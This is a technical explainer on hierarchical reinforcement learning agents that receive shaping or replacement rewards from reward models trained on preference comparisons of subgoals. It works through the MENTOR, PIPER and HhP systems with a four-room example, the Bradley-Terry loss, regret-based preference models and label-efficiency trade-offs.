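# Reward models learned from human preferences as shaping bonuses for hierarchical agents

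## Two-level agents and why they are given extra reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A hierarchical agent has one level that picks intermediate targets and another that works out the movements to reach them. Many of the tasks researchers set such agents give reward only at the end, so an untrained agent has almost nothing to learn from. One response is to ask people to compare pairs of intermediate targets, train a neural network on their answers, and give the agent extra reward according to the network's scores. The network is called a reward model, and the extra reward, added to the task's own to guide learning, is called a shaping bonus. Few published systems combine all of these parts, and many that come close use a script in place of the human judge, so it matters whether the labels behind a result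 came from people or a script.

### States, rewards and values

At each time step the agent is in some state, which for a robot might be the position and speed of every joint. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a long survey of hierarchical methods, state the aim in the standard way: find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

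G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later reward count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives with the third action adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the return. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect when it follows a given policy from there, and the value of an action in that state is the return it can expect when it takes that action first and then follows the policy.

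Many learning algorithms work by estimating these values. Q-learning, probably the best known, moves its estimate for an action slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. A reward therefore affects the estimates in the state just before it first, then those in the state before that. Until an agent receives a reward, these updates can't teach it which actions lead to one.

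### How the two levels share the work

In a two-level agent, the high-level policy observes the current state and chooses a subgoal, an intermediate state for the low-level policy to reach. The low-level policy observes the state and the subgoal and chooses basic actions, such as the torque at each joint. After a while, the high-level policy chooses another subgoal, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends.

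Designs differ in how long the low-level policy pursues each subgoal. In HIRO, the agent introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018), the high-level policy sets a new subgoal after a fixed number of time steps, usually written k or c. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017) lets the low-level policy act until it reaches the subgoal or uses up a set number of attempts. *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) lets it continue until it reaches the subgoal or the episode ends.

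Each level has its own reward. In HIRO, a subgoal is a desired change in the robot's position and posture, and the low-level reward at each step is minus the distance between the robot's current position and posture and the ones the subgoal specifies. The low-level policy can therefore start learning before the task has given any reward. The high-level policy learns from the environment reward, which is the reward for the task itself.

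Each level also learns by sampling from its own replay buffer, a store of past experience. The low-level buffer gains one record per time step, containing the state, subgoal, action, low-level reward and next state. The high-level buffer gains one record per decision, containing the state at the start, the subgoal, the total environment reward collected during the attempt, and the state at the end. Whether the low-level policy should also receive environment reward is an open design question. Dayan and Hinton, who proposed an early manager-and-worker scheme in 1993, argued that it should not, but some later systems give it both kinds of reward. Klissarov and colleagues write that nobody has yet examined the trade-off thoroughly.

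Two-level agents are attractive because they shorten the chain of decisions. A task that takes hundreds of basic actions may need only a handful of high-level choices, so a reward at the end is only a few choices away from the start. However, a badly chosen set of skills or subgoals may rule out the best policy, which basic actions alone can always express.

Much of the literature uses options where this report uses subgoals. An option is a packaged skill consisting of the states in which it may start, a policy for acting, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A grasping option, for example, might start whenever an object is close and stop once the gripper holds it. A subgoal is a place to reach, and the surrounding loop determines when to abandon it. One can treat any subgoal as an option that may start anywhere, follows the shared low-level policy, and stops on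 arrival or after a fixed number of steps. The difference matters to whoever supplies the preferences, because they can compare two subgoals as places but must judge what each skill does along the way to compare two options.

### Four rooms in a row

In an invented example, rooms A, B, C and D lie in a row, and a robot starts in A. At each decision, the high-level policy must choose a room other than the one the robot is in. The low-level policy can reach only adjacent rooms, so if the chosen room is further away, the attempt fails and the robot ends up where it was. Reaching D earns an environment reward of 1 and ends the episode. No other move earns any environment reward.

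The discount is 0.9 per high-level decision, however many basic actions each attempt takes. HIRO's high-level records follow the same convention: they add up the reward inside an attempt without discounting it. (The formal theory of options discounts every time step inside the attempt too, which would only clutter the example.)

The direct route is to name B, then C, then D. These decisions give rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so without any bonus the route is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 from room A. It is worth 0.9 from B and 1 from C. One wasted decision, such as naming D while still in A, lowers the value from A to 0.729.

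### When the task rarely pays

The example has nine combinations of current room and named room, and only naming D from C is rewarded. A high-level policy that names rooms at random needs 18 decisions on average to reach D, compared with three on the direct route. The average of 18 assumes that the low-level policy already walks through doorways perfectly. If it is still learning, the first reward takes longer to arrive.

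In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) formally define reward as sparse when a very small but nonzero share of all possible transitions give more than the base reward, which is typically zero. They then show that this share is a poor measure of difficulty. Their test world had 101 transitions, three of them rewarded. When they removed up to four unrewarded transitions, the share of rewarded ones rose, but an agent exploring at random found the exit less often.

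Whether reward arrives near the steps the task requires seems to matter more. In a second test, the two researchers used a grid world in which team members must block laser beams so that others can pass, and crossing a beam earns no reward. Neither the hierarchical method HAVEN nor MASER, which builds extra reward around subgoals it identifies itself, did better than a simpler method without subgoals. On another map, the researchers rewarded the agents the first time each one crossed each laser. Learning became much faster, but the resulting policy got worse as they increased the delay before this reward from zero to four steps.

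In these experiments, the researchers wrote the extra reward by hand, without a reward model or preference labels, and the agents had no hierarchy. The result therefore supports rewarding intermediate steps soon after they happen, but it does not show whether scores learned from comparisons are accurate enough to be used this way.

In a two-level agent, sparse reward mainly affects the high-level policy, since the low-level policy has its own reward for approaching subgoals. But Klissarov and colleagues point out that it can also affect the low-level policy, because a poorly trained high-level policy may set subgoals that do not help the low-level policy progress.

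### Training both levels at once

Extra reward would be useful even if the low-level policy were finished before high-level training began, but researchers usually train the two policies together. The results of a high-level choice then keep changing while the low-level policy is still learning, a difficulty known as non-stationarity.

Early in training, the robot is in room A and the high-level policy names B as the subgoal, but the low-level policy fails to find the doorway. The high-level store records that the robot started in A, was given subgoal B, ended in A and received a reward of 0. A thousand episodes later, the low-level policy gets through the doorway every time, but the high-level policy still learns from the old record, which is now wrong about what naming B leads to. Levy and colleagues identify a second cause of instability. Even between updates, a low-level policy that explores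 by adding random noise to its actions will produce different outcomes for the same subgoal. Both causes make it harder for the high-level policy to learn the value of a choice, because that depends on a fairly stable distribution of outcomes.

The usual fix is relabelling, which means rewriting stored records before learning from them. HIRO compares ten candidate subgoals for each old record and keeps the one that makes the recorded actions most likely under the current low-level policy. Levy and colleagues replace the original subgoal with the state the agent reached. In their example, a robot heads for one point but uses up its five actions and stops at another. The rewritten record lists the second point as the subgoal the high-level policy set, so it shows the result a perfect low-level policy would have achieved with that subgoal.

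HIRO's repair is only partial. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) explains that even with the best substitute subgoal, the current low-level policy does not reproduce the old actions exactly. The states that followed those actions may therefore never recur, and the error builds up over the length of the attempt.

The other standard difficulty is a subgoal that the low-level policy cannot reach. *PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) lists this and non-stationarity as the two problems it addresses. Suppose the high-level policy keeps choosing D as the subgoal from room A. Every attempt fails, so the high-level store fills with zeros. If the low-level policy is rewarded only for reaching the subgoal, it cannot improve either, because every action earns the same reward.

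The two difficulties are hard to tell apart from the records in the high-level store. Early in training, naming B and naming D from room A both produce a record of the robot still in A with no reward. The environment reward therefore doesn't distinguish B, a good choice badly carried out, from D, a bad choice.

### Three ways to pay a learned score

A reward model can tell them apart if its scores are sensible. In the four-room example, it gives A a score of 0, B 0.4, C 0.7 and D 1.0. Designers can turn these scores into high-level reward in three ways.

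They can add the score to the environment reward, usually after multiplying it by some weight. This is a shaping bonus in the plain sense. They can drop the environment reward from high-level learning and pay the score alone, which makes it a replacement reward. Or they can treat the scores as a potential function, a function that rates states, and pay the change in potential from one state to the next on top of the environment reward:

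extra reward = γ × (score of the new room) − (score of the old room)

Ng and colleagues introduced this last form in 1999, and its appeal is policy invariance: it leaves the set of best policies unchanged. (Molinghen and Lenaerts print the formula with the two states exchanged; the version above is the standard one.)

The table gives the total high-level reward for some successful moves, with a bonus weight of 1. Because these moves succeed, the room named is also the room reached, so the reward is the same whichever one the model scores.

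| Move | Environment reward alone | Score added as a bonus | Score as replacement | Change in potential added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| C back to B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.34 |

The bonus and replacement columns match because the environment gives no reward on any of these moves. They differ only at D, where the bonus version gives 1 + 1.0 = 2.0 and the replacement version gives 1.0. In a task with sparse reward, the two schemes therefore give the same reward for most of an episode, which may be one reason people often call all three schemes "bonuses". The potential version differs from the other two from the first move onward. It rewards progress and penalizes going back, while the other two give the robot 0.4 for returning to B.

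The main published systems that train high-level policies on preference labels use replacement. In MENTOR, the high-level reward is the model's score plus a small term that encourages varied choices, and most of the labels came from scripts. Singh and colleagues also use the learned score as the high-level reward, and they generate their labels from the task's sparse reward, with no human judge. Under replacement, the reward of 1 that the environment gives at D can affect the high-level policy only through the labels.

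## Training a reward model on comparisons of subgoals

Each preference label records only which of two options a judge preferred, or that the judge had no preference. Training on perhaps a few hundred of these labels produces a network that can score any subgoal. The meaning of that score depends on what the judge was comparing.

### What the judge compares

In MENTOR, the judge compares two single decisions. Zhou and colleagues draw two records from the high-level store, each containing the agent's state and the subgoal it chose there, and show them with the final goal. They built a simple interface for human annotators in Four Rooms, a task set on a flat map with four rooms in a two-by-two grid. Coloured circles mark the positions, and the annotator decides which record is more useful for learning. The annotator types 0 or 1 to pick a record, or 2 if they can't separate them, in which case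 the program stores a label of 0.5.

Most of MENTOR's labels came from a script with a cruder rule. In five of the six tasks, it picks the subgoal with the shorter straight-line distance to the final goal. The rule ignores the state in which the agent chose the subgoal, so these labels cannot teach the model that a subgoal is good from one place and poor from another. Straight-line distance would be misleading in the sixth task, Four Rooms, because the agent starts in the bottom right room and the goal is in the top right one, but the route runs through the two rooms on the left. There the script uses a hand-written score, which required knowing the route, with a penalty of 1 in the starting room, 0.6 and 0.3 in the next two, and none in the goal's room.

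In PIPER, Singh and colleagues compare pairs of subgoal sequences, which a program labels. The program scores each attempt at a subgoal 0 if it ended close to the final goal and −1 otherwise, and marks the sequence with the higher total as preferred. Early in training, almost no attempt reaches the final goal, so almost every comparison is a tie. To avoid this, the program picks a state that the agent visited in one of the two sequences and treats it as the goal.

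In the earlier example of rooms A, B, C and D in a row, one sequence of three attempts might end in B, C and C, and another in A, B and B. Each attempt that misses the goal scores −1. With D as the goal, both sequences total −3. The first sequence is better if the goal is C (−1 against −3), and the second is better if the goal is B (−1 against −2). (The full rule adds a term for how easily the low-level policy can reach each subgoal.) These results don't conflict, but a model can fit them all only if it receives the goal as an input. A label on a sequence also doesn't show which decision made the difference, so the network has to infer that from many overlapping pairs.

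Pinsler and colleagues (2018), in *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, apply preferences to the outcomes of skills. They assume that a person ranks attempts by a few features of the result, so the reward model needs to score only a short description of the outcome. For a grasp, that description might include how firmly the gripper holds the object at the end. Scoring this description should require fewer labels than scoring the whole movement, but the model cannot penalize mistakes made during the movement unless they affected the outcome. HERON, another preference-based method, uses "hierarchical" to describe feedback signals ranked by importance, not a two-level agent.

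### From a label to a score

All the network has to go on is which option won, so designers need a rule that connects scores to choices. MENTOR and PIPER both use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two options have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the judge prefers option 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

When the options are sequences, r₁ and r₂ are the sums of the scores along each. In the four-room example, C has a score of 0.7 and B has 0.4. The difference is 0.3, so the model predicts that the judge will prefer C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57.

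Training adjusts the network to make the labels it has seen more probable. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the judge preferred option 1, 0 and 1 if the judge preferred option 2, and 0.5 each for a tie. The loss is −log 0.57, or about 0.55, if the judge picks C over B, and about 0.85 if the judge picks B. A model that gives both options a 50% chance in every comparison has a loss of 0.69 whatever the labels are. Training adjusts each score in proportion to the gap between the label and the prediction. After a vote for C, that gap is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43, so training raises C's score and lowers B's. After a tie, it moves the two scores closer together.

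MENTOR's network can only output scores between 0 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 1, which the formula converts to a 73% probability of preferring the higher-scored subgoal. Even if every judge chose D over A, the model would still give the opposite choice a probability of at least 27%. The loss on such a pair can't fall below 0.31, and training keeps pushing the two scores towards the ends of the range.

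This can distort the scores in between. Suppose a judge always prefers the room nearer to D and compares every pair of rooms equally often. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when A and B both score 0 and C and D both score 1. The average loss is then 0.44, compared with 0.46 for evenly spaced scores, even though the judge never called A and B equal. The network may not reach these scores if training stops early or includes some pairs more often than others, and Zhou and colleagues report that the learned scores in Four Rooms came close to the script's own. The problem is also easy to avoid by multiplying the difference between the scores by 10 before applying the formula, which would let the model predict almost any probability while its outputs stayed between 0 and 1.

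### What comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 points to every room's score in the example would leave every prediction unchanged, including the 57% preference for C over B. The same holds for sequences, provided that both have the same number of decisions. No number of labels can determine this constant, but it can change which policy is best in tasks whose episodes vary in length, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Restricting scores to a fixed range narrows the choice of constant but doesn't fully determine it. For example, scores that run from 0 to 0.3 give the same predictions if 0.7 is added to each, so that they run from 0.7 to 1.

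Comparisons of single decisions, as in MENTOR, also contain no information about the discount because they don't involve later rewards, so the designer has to choose the discount.

A less obvious problem is that comparisons may not show how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so it is better than the safe action only in the first case. But a perfectly consistent judge who compares outcomes gives the same labels in both cases, preferring the prize to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. A judge who sometimes makes mistakes provides more information. Mistakes are rarer when the difference between outcomes is larger, so their frequency shows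 how large it is.

Choosing a subgoal is a gamble whenever the low-level policy may fail to reach it. MENTOR's script and PIPER's program each always label as preferred the option that scores higher under their own rule. A reward model can learn the order of the options from these labels, but the gaps between its scores depend largely on the network's range and how it was trained. A high-level policy's choice between a risky subgoal and a safe one depends on those gaps.

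### Total reward or regret

The Bradley-Terry formula needs one number for each option, and researchers disagree about which number people have in mind. The usual assumption is that people judge a stretch of behaviour by its total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that regret describes people better. Regret measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available choices. For a single decision it is the advantage with its sign reversed, where

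advantage = value of making this choice and then acting optimally − value of acting optimally from the start

The best choice has an advantage of 0, and any worse choice has a negative advantage. For a longer stretch, the regret model uses the sum of the advantages in the formula in place of total reward.

In the four-room example, naming D as the subgoal while in A lowers the value from 0.81 to 0.729, so its advantage is −0.081. Turning back from C to B lowers the value from 1 to 0.81.

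| Decision | Environment reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| In A, name B | 0 | 0 |
| In A, name D (fails) | 0 | −0.081 |
| In B, name C | 0 | 0 |
| In C, name B | 0 | −0.19 |
| In C, name D | 1 | 0 |

Someone who judges by total reward would rate the first four decisions equally and prefer the last. Someone who judges by regret would object to naming D in A and to turning back from C, but would have no preference between naming B in A and naming D in C, because each is the best choice where it is made.

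Knox and colleagues tested the total-reward and regret accounts on people they recruited online. The participants learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret fits better, but neither account predicts individual choices well, since these losses correspond to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57% under regret and 54% under total reward.

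The difference mattered more when the researchers trained reward models on these human labels. Both accounts led to nearly optimal driving with large training sets, but the regret model did so more often with small ones. The researchers had gathered some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, which had done worse than random driving without them.

All the human evidence comes from one game in which people watched basic moves rather than subgoals. The regret model also assumes that a judge can recognize the best choice. Knox and colleagues deliberately made this hard in their game, and the regret model still fitted better. The best subgoal may be even harder to recognize, because it depends on what the low-level policy can do, which a judge can't see from circles on a map.

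If people do judge by regret, a designer who assumes they judge by total reward will still get a usable model, but its scores will represent the advantage of each choice under the best policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) derives this from the fact that both accounts use the same loss and differ only in what the summed numbers represent. The paper suggests this may be one reason the total-reward assumption works so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

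An exact advantage is a convenient replacement reward for a high-level policy. The best subgoal in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so a policy maximizes its return by always choosing the best one. It can do this without looking ahead, by picking the subgoal that scores highest in the current state.

However, an advantage scores decisions, so it can't serve as a potential function, which has to score states. The best choices in A, B and C all score 0, so the change from one to the next is also 0, and the robot would get no bonus for progress along the direct route. A designer who wants a potential function should ask the judge to compare states instead of decisions.

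An advantage also goes out of date when the low-level policy changes. Naming D as the subgoal in A is a mistake only because the low-level policy can't walk that far in one attempt. If it later learned to, D would be the best subgoal to name in A, and every old label that preferred another subgoal to D there would be wrong.

The dispute is about human preferences, whereas a scripted labeler follows whatever formula its author wrote. MENTOR's distance rule ranks subgoals as locations, so its scores are more like state values than rewards or advantages.

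### Wrong labels and too few of them

Zhou and colleagues compared their human annotators' labels with their script's in Four Rooms and in FetchPush, a task in which a robot arm pushes a block to a target on a table. The labels differed in 10 to 20% of cases. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to human error, but a disagreement alone doesn't show who was wrong. In FetchPush, the script uses only the distance from subgoal to goal, while a person may have also considered the block's current position.

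In the same tests, the reward model's accuracy on its training data settled at about 75% in Four Rooms and 80% in FetchPush. Accuracy is usually even lower on new pairs, which matter once the high-level policy starts choosing subgoals nobody has labelled.

Some of this error is unavoidable if the labels contradict one another. Suppose a judge picks the worse of two subgoals at random 15% of the time. The best prediction then gives the better subgoal an 85% chance of being picked, which requires a score difference of about 1.7. MENTOR's scores can differ by at most 1, which limits its predictions to about 73%. That limit is high enough only if the judge is wrong at least 27% of the time, which is more than the highest rate of disagreement Zhou and colleagues measured.

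More labels would average out random mistakes, but the high level produces little to label. In a 100-step episode of MENTOR, the low-level store gains 100 records and the high-level store often gains just one. Early in training, when most attempts fail, a single subgoal can use up the whole episode. Other preference-based methods begin with a phase in which the agent explores without labels, so that the judge has varied behaviour to compare. Zhou and colleagues consider this inefficient at the high level because each episode adds so few records.

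Zhou and colleagues try to get more out of each label by drawing pairs only from recent episodes. Early on, a robot in the four-room example might choose between A and B most of the time. Once it reliably reaches C, another label comparing A with B is wasted, while one comparing C with D affects its next decision. They compared the two ways of sampling in Four Rooms, using scripted labels. When pairs came from all stored episodes, training was spread over the entire map and took more computation. Their evidence is maps of the learned scores, and they don't report accuracy on new pairs.

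Recent episodes can also be too similar. If the high-level policy has settled on a few subgoals, the judge sees only those and can't indicate that another would be better. The reward model then doesn't learn to score the alternative highly, so its scores don't lead the policy to try it. MENTOR's high-level reward therefore includes a term that encourages varied choices. Without this term, the reward model learned poorly in Four Rooms.

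PIPER's judge is a program, so it can relabel the same pair of sequences under several substitute goals with almost no extra work. A human judge would have to answer a new question for each goal.

### When both levels need comparisons

MENTOR and PIPER collect preferences only about high-level decisions, because the low-level policy already gets a reward for reaching its subgoal. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if people had to supply all the reward at both levels, judging only the short low-level attempts and building up the rest from those judgments would not be enough in general.

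In their setting, the high-level policy makes a fixed number of decisions, each followed by a low-level attempt of fixed length. For example, ten decisions with 50 steps each make an episode of 500 steps. The judge's feedback is reliable only up to the length of one attempt or of one sequence of high-level decisions, whichever is longer. In this example the limit is 50 steps, so the judge can't reliably assess a whole episode. Their running example is an essay. The high-level policy picks the arguments, the low-level policy writes each one out, and the judge can assess a paragraph or an outline but not the whole text.

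If the judge gives numerical ratings, low-level feedback is enough to learn the high-level policy. The ratings of the steps in an attempt add up to a reward for the high-level decision that started it, so the agent can compare different decisions. Low-level preferences don't provide this common scale. For example, a judge who compares two versions of the same argument in an essay shows which is better written, but not whether the essay should make a different argument. Yan and Lipton show that for any deterministic way of learning the high-level policy from these comparisons, there is a task where the result falls short of the best policy by an amount that does not shrink with more low-level labels.

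High-level comparisons can fill the gap, but the judge then has to imagine how well the agent will carry out each step. Yan and Lipton consider asking the judge to assess a plan as the agent would execute it now, which means keeping up with a low-level policy that is still learning. They also consider asking the judge to assume perfect execution, which is easier but introduces a bias because the low-level policy is not perfect.

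The paper calculates how that bias affects the error. When the judge takes current ability into account, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labels at each level, so halving it takes four times as many labels. When the judge assumes perfect execution, the part of the error that depends on low-level labels shrinks only with the fourth root of their number, so halving that part takes 16 times as many.

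These results rest on four assumptions:

- For every subgoal, some low-level policy reaches it with certainty.
- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the same unknown weights everywhere.
- The judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to total reward.
- Instructions can make the judge give enough weight to reaching the subgoal, which in the proofs means at least twice the most reward an episode could otherwise pay.

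The learning method also needs a fairly accurate simulator of the environment, and the available subgoals limit how well the final policy can perform.

If the assumption of shared weights holds, the agent may not need high-level labels. When it can learn from comparisons of paragraphs how much the judge cares about every feature on which outlines differ, it can work out which outline is better without them. Yan and Lipton find that it should then use low-level labels alone, because the error shrinks as 1/√N and imagined execution introduces no bias. The assumption about total reward is more doubtful if Knox and colleagues are right about regret, and the first assumption fails for an agent that may choose subgoals it can't reach.

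The existing systems also differ on Yan and Lipton's two questions. MENTOR's distance script gives a subgoal the same label whether or not the low-level policy can reach it, which amounts to assuming perfect execution. PIPER's program bases its labels on where each attempt ended, so they reflect the low-level policy's ability at the time. This avoids the bias at first, but the labels become less accurate as the low-level policy improves.

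## Feeding the learned reward to the high-level policy

A reward model has to work while the rest of the agent is changing. The high-level policy tries new subgoals, the low-level policy gets better at reaching them, and each batch of labels changes the reward model's scores. Rewards that the agent stored earlier may therefore differ from those the current model would assign.

MENTOR and PIPER use the learned score as a replacement reward. HhP (hierarchical human preferences) adds the score to the environment reward, so it comes closest to a plain shaping bonus. Bougie (2021) describes HhP in a chapter of the thesis *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Improved Cognitive Capabilities*. The chapter has the same title as a 2022 journal article by Bougie and Ichise.

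### HhP adds the score to the environment reward

HhP's high-level policy picks from a list of candidate subgoals, and a separate low-level policy learns to reach each one. During training, the program shows a judge an image of a state and images of two subgoals. The judge picks the better subgoal, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. If the judge declines, the program discards the pair. The reward model learns from these answers with the same Bradley-Terry formula as MENTOR and PIPER. But the loss Bougie prints has no term for ties, so a tie doesn't move the two subgoals' scores closer together as it does in the other two systems.

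When the high-level policy chooses a subgoal, it receives

reward = 0.7 × environment return + 0.3 × score of the subgoal in that state

where the environment return is what the task pays while the low-level policy pursues the subgoal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so this is equivalent to paying the full environment reward plus a bonus with a weight of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

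The bonus's effective weight can change during training. Because the reward model's scores drift, the program divides each one by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the score returns. If this estimate halves, the bonus for a given score doubles relative to the environment reward.

The table applies HhP's formula to the four rooms in a row, where B scores 0.4 and D scores 1.0. It omits the division and the extra terms that MENTOR adds to its score.

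| Decision | Where the robot ends up | HhP | Score alone, as in MENTOR and PIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, name B | B | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| In A, name B | A (fails) | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| In C, name D | D | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| In C, name D | C (fails) | 0.3 | 1.0 |

All three systems score the subgoal the policy selected, whether or not the robot reached it. Only HhP gives a larger reward for reaching D. Bougie gives a related reason for adding the score to the environment reward: people make mistakes, and a high-level policy that still receives environment reward can learn to override their judgments or find options they didn't know about. Until the policy has earned some environment reward, it can't do this, and only the learned score distinguishes one subgoal from another, as in the other two systems.

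HhP requests a label from the judge when the uncertainty of the reward model's score exceeds a threshold. It measures uncertainty by running the same state and subgoal through the network 500 times, switching off a random selection of units each time, and calculating how much the results vary. A more common method is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ, but Bougie found this less accurate with very few labels.

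The low-level policies receive a reward of 1 for reaching their subgoal, −1 for ending an attempt without reaching it, and a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus is based on the prediction error of a network trained to match the output of a second network with fixed random weights. This error is large in states the agent has rarely seen and shrinks as the agent returns to them. All the low-level policies share one curiosity network, so the bonus for a state shrinks for all of them when any of them visits it often.

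The program also uses curiosity to find candidate subgoals. It keeps four older copies of the curiosity network and looks for states where the current network's error is unusually far below that of the older copies. It adds such a state to the list of subgoals if the state is different enough from those already there. In the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, one of the subgoals it found was picking up a key. Because the list keeps growing, the reward model regularly has to score subgoals that nobody has compared, and its scores for these are likely to be uncertain.

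### MENTOR rewrites its stored rewards

MENTOR does not store the environment reward in its high-level replay buffer. Each record contains the state in which the high-level policy chose a subgoal, that subgoal, the state at the end of the attempt, the final goal, and the reward model's score. The task can influence high-level learning only through the final goal, which is an input to the reward model, and through whatever the judge considers when giving preferences.

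After each episode, the program trains both policies on stored records. At set intervals, such as every 50 episodes, it draws pairs of recent decisions, collects labels and updates the reward model. It then recalculates the rewards in the high-level store using the new scores.

Suppose an early version of the model gives D a score of 0.5, and the agent stores that reward for naming D in C. After more labels, the score rises to 1.0. If the old reward stayed, the agent would learn from records with different rewards for the same decision, and its value estimate would end up somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0. Replacing the old reward with the new score removes the contradiction without any new labels or movement by the robot. PEBBLE, a 2021 preference-based method for agents with a single level, also relabels stored experience. Relabeling is especially valuable at the high level, where records are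 scarce.

HhP divides the rewards by the standard deviation, which keeps them at a similar size but can't correct old scores that put two subgoals in the wrong order.

MENTOR also adds an entropy term to the high-level reward, to keep the policy from settling on a few subgoals:

reward = score − 0.1 × log(probability with which the policy chose this subgoal)

A subgoal that the policy chooses 90% of the time earns about 0.01 extra, while one it chooses 5% of the time earns 0.30. For a single decision, the policy that does best under this formula chooses each subgoal with a probability proportional to exp(score / 0.1). If two subgoals differ by 0.3 in score, it picks the better one 20 times as often. If they differ by 0.05, it picks the better one only about 1.6 times as often. The term therefore keeps subgoals with similar scores in use but has little effect when the model clearly favours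 one. (MENTOR's subgoals are points in a continuous space, so the formula uses a probability density, but the effect is the same.)

The extra exploration matters because the reward model can be wrong about a subgoal early on, or the subgoal may be too far away at first. MENTOR limits how far away a subgoal may be and relaxes the limit as the low-level policy improves. In FetchPickAndPlace, where a robot arm lifts a block to a target, Zhou and colleagues found that replacing the high-level entropy term with a curiosity bonus gave worse results. They explain that the policy may have tried a subgoal many times before it became a good choice, so a curiosity bonus no longer rewards it. The entropy term avoids this problem because it depends only on how often the policy chooses the subgoal now.

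### PIPER rescores records with a slower copy of the model

PIPER's high-level store contains environment reward, but the high-level policy never learns from it. When the program draws a batch of records for training, it replaces each stored reward with the reward model's score for that state and subgoal. This serves the same purpose as MENTOR's rewriting but takes less computation, because the program rescores only the records it is about to use, from a store that can hold ten million.

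Environment reward affects the high-level policy only through the preference labels. A program generates these labels from the task's success check, usually after replacing the final goal with a state the agent visited. The labels contain no information that the environment couldn't provide, so it isn't obvious why a reward model trained on them should help.

The likely benefit is partial credit. In the earlier four-room example, a sequence whose attempts ended in B, C and C beat one whose attempts ended in A, B and B when the goal was C. To fit this label, the reward model raises the total score of the winning sequence. That can raise the score of its first decision too, although the attempt ended in B and the success check alone gives it −1, the same as any other miss. Some of this credit will be undeserved, but other comparisons can correct it. The model can also apply what it learned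 about goals the agent has reached to a final goal that it hasn't. (The final goal has to be among its inputs for this to work, although Singh and colleagues leave it out of the formula for rescoring.)

Without the replacement goals, PIPER learned much more slowly when a robot arm had to push a block or pick it up and place it, but removing them made little difference in a maze and a kitchen task. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that a person could express preferences their program can't reproduce, such as preferring a route that avoids hitting walls.

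Rescoring creates another problem. Each training step changes the reward model, so a policy that always uses the latest scores is learning from a reward that keeps moving. PIPER therefore scores records with a second copy of the model, whose weights follow those of the latest one:

new copy = τ × latest model + (1 − τ) × old copy

A small τ makes the copy change slowly. Singh and colleagues list an averaging coefficient of 0.8, which in this formula would move the copy quickly, 80% of the way to the latest model at each step. Some programs instead define the coefficient as the share of the old copy to keep. In that case, the copy would move 20% of the way at each step and cover about two-thirds of the distance in five steps if the latest model didn't change. The copy lags by only a few steps under either definition, but PIPER performed worse and its training became less stable when the researchers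 removed the copy.

### Stale rewards and stale end states

Singh and colleagues argue that rescoring eliminates non-stationarity, because the reward model's score doesn't depend on the low-level policy's changing behaviour. Elsewhere they write that PIPER "mitigates" the problem, which is easier to defend because rescoring updates the reward in each record, but the state at the end of the attempt still comes from an older low-level policy.

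Rescoring the earlier record of a failed attempt to reach B from A gives it B's current score. The record still lists A as the end state, although the current low-level policy would reach B. The agent estimates a decision's value by adding the discounted value of the end state to the reward, so its estimate here uses the value of A instead of B.

The effect is easy to calculate if every score in the example is 1 lower, which changes none of the model's predictions about labels. B then scores −0.6, C scores −0.3 and D scores 0. On the direct route, the value is −0.3 from B and −0.87 from A. A fresh record of naming B in A gives the correct estimate:

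−0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.87

The old record gives a lower one, even after rescoring:

−0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.87) ≈ −1.38

A good choice still looks poor because the low-level policy used to carry it out badly.

A task with sparse reward also has little stale reward to fix. The environment gives the same reward for naming B in A whether or not the robot gets through the doorway. A stored environment reward can be out of date only when the attempt might have reached the final goal, as when the policy names D in C. For all other decisions, only the recorded end state goes stale. Rescoring also replaces an uninformative reward with an informative one, which may explain much of PIPER's success, but this benefit is separate from fixing stale rewards.

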